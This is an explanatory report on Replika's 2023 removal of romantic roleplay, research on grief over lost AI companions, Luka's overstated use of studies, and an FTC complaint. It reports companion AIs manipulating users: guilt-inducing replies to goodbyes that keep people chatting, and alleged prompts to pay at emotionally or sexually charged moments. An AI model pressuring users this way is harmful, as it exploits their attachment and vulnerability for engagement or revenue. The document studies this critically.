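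Luka had reason to expect that many users would care about losing romance. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, recorded during these events, Kuyda estimated that 40 percent of users wanted a romantic partner. She said this had been a surprise, but that the company "should have known better". Her estimate is much higher than the small number she gave Rödder in 2025.

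Kuyda told Tong that Luka had never promised adult content and that users were never supposed to get so involved. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said the company had emphasized sexual role play once it realized this could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Luka had lured users with promises of sex, though she acknowledged it had briefly run ads for "NSFW" (not safe for work) pictures. Luka also charged users to make their companion a romantic partner, so users had good reason to think romance was part of the product.

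Kuyda's comparison with a smarter husband describes an upgrade. Study 5 gives it some support, but the February 2023 change was closer to the cold companion in Study 4, which people expected to mourn much more. The two studies had different participants, so comparing them is imprecise, but the comparison suggests that rejection hurt users more than sudden change alone would have. Kuyda also said that users accept gradual changes, which none of the five studies tested.

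Study 4 supports version history as a partial remedy, but its participants learned they could go back at the same time as the change. Replika users waited seven weeks for that option, and people who had joined since the beginning of February did not get it. The Reddit posts in Study 3 end on February 28, so they cannot show whether getting the old companion back relieved anyone.

### Later research on losing a companion

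The uncertainty during those seven weeks may have added to users' distress. In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab studied how people on Reddit described losing AI companions. They used a language model to find relevant posts in five forums, including r/Replika, and read about 800 by hand. People who thought the loss was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, watched the companion fail again and called the cycle an addiction. People who thought the loss was final more often looked back on the relationship and moved on.

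This seems to conflict with Study 4, in which being able to go back reduced mourning. That may be because participants in Study 4 were guaranteed that they could go back, while many Reddit users could only hope to. Butterworth told Tong that he sometimes saw glimpses of the old Lily Rose before she turned cold again. Poonsiriwong and colleagues did not measure how long anyone's grief lasted, and people who had moved on may have stopped posting, so their explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

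Replika users also continued to lose companions after 2023. *Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) follows a middle-aged autistic businesswoman who lost Xander, her companion of six months, to a software update. Hollis recruited her from r/Replika in May 2025, well after Kuyda had presented the version history as a remedy. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

Users of other companies' chatbots have reacted similarly. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back after users objected. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, most of the 58 users surveyed by the researcher Banks found it a complex emotional event, and they often described it as a death. Many tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

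To look for a general pattern, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, identified 30 changes or shutdowns that disrupted relationships with AI companions, including Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, and analyzed the 19 with enough data. Using about 7 million Reddit posts and comments, they compared those from the 90 days before each event with those from the two weeks after it began. They also tracked forums about movies, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends.

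On average, the odds that a post or comment contained anxious language rose by 10 percent when a disruption began, and the odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5 percent. If 1 percent of posts had contained suicidal language before, the increase would bring that to about 1.1 percent. The 95 percent interval for suicidal language runs from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise, so the average effect is uncertain.

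The results were clearer when Do and colleagues compared types of disruption. Suicidal language increased more when a change removed or severely restricted something users relied on for the relationship. Loneliness increased more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model. They classified the removal of ERP as having both problems and as coming without adequate notice. They also cited an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which warning people before an AI interaction ended reduced their feelings of loss, especially among those who were more attached.

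The researchers may have overestimated the average harm, because they included most changes only if users had visibly objected. As in Study 3, they measured language in forums, not illness.

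## What Kuyda and Luka said the research shows

Luka began using the Stanford survey in its publicity on January 22, 2024, the day the article appeared. According to 404 Media, an account that seemed to represent the company announced "Replika's first Stanford study" on Reddit and said the study showed how the app can help people "feel better and live happier lives". Over the next two years, Kuyda cited research in interviews as evidence that Replika helps with loneliness and suicidal thoughts, but she also said Replika was not a mental health app.

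### The statements, 2024 to 2026

The Reddit post claimed more than the survey supported. The survey did not measure happiness, and it measured loneliness only once, so it could not show that anyone had come to feel better. Calling the study "Replika's" also suggests a joint project, which does not fit the Stanford team's account of its limited contact with the company.

That same month, Kuyda announced that Luka was launching Tomo, an AI mental health coach. 404 Media describes the launch as following the Stanford study, but the students surveyed had used Replika in 2021, not Tomo. Maples and colleagues also wrote that therapy was not a key service of Replika at the time, and that the app included therapeutic conversations "out of an abundance of caution".

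On February 16, 2024, Kuyda discussed the survey on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *AI Friends, Real Relationships with Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's Founder & CEO*. The producers titled one chapter "Nature published study by Stanford on Replika and mental health", but the survey appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a specialist journal from the company that publishes *Nature*. According to The Luddite, the blog hostile to the Stanford team, Kuyda also invoked Stanford and *Nature*, and nobody in the interview used the word "student". A listener could easily have taken the finding to be about Replika users in general.

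The episode opens with a clip of the host, not Kuyda, talking about reducing the number of suicides "by something like 25% or more". The survey contains no such figure and no data on deaths. At the US rate of roughly 14 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a one-year trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 25 percent reduction. Even with participants at ten times that risk, it would need about 160,000 in each group.

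Luka also cited the survey in the app. In May 2026 The Luddite reproduced a setup screen for new Replika users, which credits Stanford University with the statement that users reported "stimulation of other human relationships, not displacement". The words look like a quotation, but the survey article says that participants were more likely to report stimulation than displacement. Luka's wording denies any displacement, although about 80 participants described it.

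Kuyda described the app more modestly in her interview with Masters of Scale, apparently from late 2024. When the host asked what happens when a user talks about suicide, she said Replika directs the person to a hotline or other experts, and added, "We're not a mental health app and we're not advertising anything like that." She said Replika was "not equipped to solve this". That is a sensible position for a company to take about people in crisis, and it matches how the app worked in 2021, but it is hard to reconcile with Luka's use of a survey about suicide to promote the app.

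In an interview recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026, Kuyda, by then an adviser to Replika, told Rödder that "a study we did with Harvard that was published in Nature" showed that Replika can reduce loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The finding on suicidal thoughts came from Stanford and was not published in *Nature*. Kuyda may have been combining it with Harvard's experiments on AI companions and loneliness. Harvard's main study of Replika users, by De Freitas and colleagues, was about closeness and grief, and did not test whether the app makes people less lonely or suicidal.

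### Suicidal thoughts

The claim about suicidal thoughts rests on the accounts of 30 students, with no comparison group, so correcting the university and journal would not make it much stronger. Laestadius and colleagues collected similar testimony on Reddit, but it has the same weakness.

The best available comparison, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, suggests the opposite. Suicidal language became more common among Replika users than among similar Reddit users. Results for other kinds of distress were less consistent. For example, one of the study's two methods showed that Replika users wrote about 20 percent fewer anxious posts than similar users of voice assistants. The increase in suicidal language was therefore not just part of a general rise in negative writing, but it does not establish that the app caused suicidal thoughts.

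The researchers argued that a randomized trial of AI companions would be neither practical nor ethical, because people adopt them for their own reasons. But two teams have randomly assigned people to use Replika. Neither team reported suicidal thoughts as an outcome, and a trial that recruited suicidal people would need much stronger safeguards than their studies had.

Research on other chatbots cannot fill this gap. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* discusses the Stanford figure and a trial in which Woebot, a chatbot designed to treat mental health problems, moderately reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks. The review also cites a test of 29 chatbots on the market, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. It concludes that a chatbot's effectiveness depends on whether its makers designed it for clinical use. By Kuyda's account, Luka did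 not design Replika for clinical use.

### Loneliness

Kuyda's claim about loneliness has better support, including a randomized trial of Replika itself. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a trial in which Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo randomly divided 120 severely lonely Chinese college students into two groups. Following a detailed plan, one group regularly told Replika how they felt, had deep conversations with it and completed its psychological assessments. The other group had the usual campus support, such as mental health events and counseling, and the researchers encouraged their teachers to pay attention to how they were doing.

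The two groups were about equally lonely at the start. After one, three and five months, the Replika group was significantly less lonely and less socially anxious. They also had more confidence in social situations and more psychological resilience.

This result differs from that of Guingrich and Graziano, whose trial found no significant effect on loneliness. The trials differed in several ways that could explain this:

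| | Lu and Guo, as described by Hedrih | Guingrich and Graziano |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 120 severely lonely college students in China | 183 adults from an online panel, not selected for loneliness |
| Use of Replika | Regular use, following a detailed plan | At least ten minutes a day, with no suggested topics |
| Control group | Campus events, counseling and attention from teachers | Online word games |
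| Length | Five months | Three weeks |
| Loneliness | Lower in the Replika group at all three follow-ups | No significant difference |

Severely lonely people have more room to improve, and five months allows more time for change than three weeks. The plan may also have helped more than the chatbot did. Regularly reflecting on feelings and writing about them may help people without a companion, and the trial had no group that did those exercises on paper.

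Expectations may have contributed too. Hedrih points out that the students probably knew which group was receiving the new treatment and may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. Because loneliness was self-reported, their expectations could have affected their answers. Guingrich and Graziano's trial used word games as the control, which is better in one respect because both groups spent time each day typing into an app. But few people would expect word games to make them less lonely, so expectations could have affected this trial too.

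Guingrich and Graziano's trial could also have missed a small benefit. They analyzed the 155 people who finished, 78 of whom had used Replika. A trial with groups of that size has about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations, usually considered close to a medium effect, and would often miss a much smaller one. Poor compliance is an unlikely explanation for the lack of a detected benefit, because participants did their assigned task an average of 6.6 days a week and sent screenshots as proof.

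On days 7 and 14, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to than people who played word games, a difference one would not expect from Kuyda's claim. On day 7, Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. This could mean that the chatbot left them wanting more contact, or that it made them more interested in other people. The difference had disappeared by day 21.

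Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also tended to think it had improved their relationships with other people. On day 21 this correlation was 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match. Yet these participants did not score significantly higher on a separate questionnaire about their social health. This is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks users what an app has done for them, but not a strong one, because the researchers compared participants' levels of social health rather than changes in those levels.

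The Harvard experiments by De Freitas and his co-authors support a narrower claim, that a conversation with an AI companion can bring brief relief. The experiments tested AI companions in general, so they cannot show how well Replika works over months.

Kuyda's statement that Replika "can" reduce loneliness is therefore reasonable if it means that some lonely people benefit under some conditions. The evidence does not show that an ordinary person who downloads the app should expect to become less lonely.

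### Harm

When Rödder mentioned studies that had found negative effects, Kuyda replied, "Maybe they're partly right." She compared AI companions to knives, which people can use to kill or to make a salad, and to smartphones, which she thought were probably bad for us in many ways but also good. She accepted that the founders of these apps, not their users, are responsible for the risks.

Kuyda did not say which findings she accepted. She told Rödder that she could not guarantee that no Replika user would die by suicide after using the app, but that "nothing like that has happened with us so far". Luka may know of no such death, but a company would often learn of one only if relatives found the conversations and contacted it. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence of safety.

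Kuyda has also argued that the technology has improved. In 2024 she told the *Washington Post* that a company cannot anticipate everything people say in a chat, but that there had been "tremendous progress" in the previous couple of years (quoted in Chow, 2025, *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint*). Newer models may well be safer, but if the app has changed too much for old reports of harm to apply, then old reports of benefit, including the Stanford survey's from 2021, no longer apply either.

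*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 Harvard study by De Freitas and two co-authors, examined how newer versions of six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 goodbyes from each app and looked for replies that put emotional pressure on the user to stay, for instance by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. Replika responded this way to 31 percent of goodbyes. The rate was between 13.5 and 59 percent for four of the other apps, and the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did it.

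In separate experiments, such replies kept people chatting after they had said goodbye, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The study did not measure mental health, so it does not show that Replika's goodbyes make anyone ill. But it is relevant to Kuyda's comment to Masters of Scale that a companion built to hold people's attention would lead in "a pretty bad direction". She proposed judging companions by whether their users flourish, meaning they have purpose, good relationships, health and financial stability. None of the Replika studies described here measured all of these. In the same interview, she said nobody yet knew whether AI companions were good or bad for children, and that children should not use them for now.

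### How many users have romantic relationships

Kuyda has claimed that a "small number" of people use Replika for romance. When Rödder remarked that many users on Reddit had intimate relationships with their companions, she said, "That's not true." Her claim puts the share far below both the Harvard teaching case's figure of about half and her own 2023 estimate that 40 percent wanted a romantic partner. The share affects how to read the rest of the research because romantic users may become more attached and have more to lose when the app changes.

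These figures may describe different groups. Luka charges for romantic relationships. If only the 500,000 paying users had them, those users would make up at most a quarter of the 2 million users that Fortune reported in 2024, and less than 2 percent of the 30 million people who have ever signed up. The teaching case's figure of half could still be right if it covered only paying or especially active users.

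The true share may also have fallen after the 2023 removal of erotic roleplay and Luka's launch of Blush, a separate app for romantic roleplay. But a drop from about half to a small number would be very large. Luka has the data to settle the question, and without a count that states who is included, Kuyda's remark is not a good reason to dismiss the earlier figures.

### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

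On January 28, 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and Tech Justice Law Project asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, to investigate Luka. Their complaint contains allegations, which the FTC does not endorse by receiving them.

The groups allege that Luka's advertisements promised therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint*, the advertisements often misstated scientific research and included testimonials from users who did not exist. Some testimonials allegedly displayed real people's social media handles to look genuine. The groups also objected to claims about language teaching and financial coaching. Encode said Replika promised users a "professional girlfriend and therapist" that would cure loneliness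 and treat mental illness.

According to The Luddite, the 66-page complaint calls Luka's use of the Stanford survey, one of the studies at issue, "de-contextualized, cherry-picked, and without crucial disclaimers". The altered quotation in the app's setup screens, which anyone can compare with the article, supports part of this criticism. Whether the alteration broke the law depends partly on what a reasonable customer would take from the quotation and whether that would affect their decision to use or pay for the app.

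According to Chow, the complaint also alleges that companions send a blurred "romantic" image and then ask the user to pay to see it, and that they suggest upgrading at emotionally or sexually charged moments. The groups argue that such features encourage emotional dependence. Studies have documented dependence among Replika users but have not isolated the effect of these features.

Replika did not respond to Chow's repeated requests for comment. Later that year, Kuyda told Rödder that she disliked the idea of regulating AI companions by law and expected the industry to develop better standards "together with researchers".

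Chow reported that it was unclear how the FTC would respond under its new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who had argued in 2024 that regulators should avoid deciding which emotional responses to permit. His argument hardly applies to the allegation about research, because an advertisement can misstate a study regardless of the emotions it produces.

In September 2025, under Ferguson, the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions. Its *Order to File a Special Report* requires seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's developer but not Luka, to provide information about their advertising, safety and handling of data. Such an order is not a finding that a company broke the law.

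Italian regulators fined Luka about $5 million in 2025 for violating data protection law, according to Rödder. The fine did not concern what Luka had said about the research. Kuyda said the matter had been resolved and was mainly about simple things such as whether the app had an age check.
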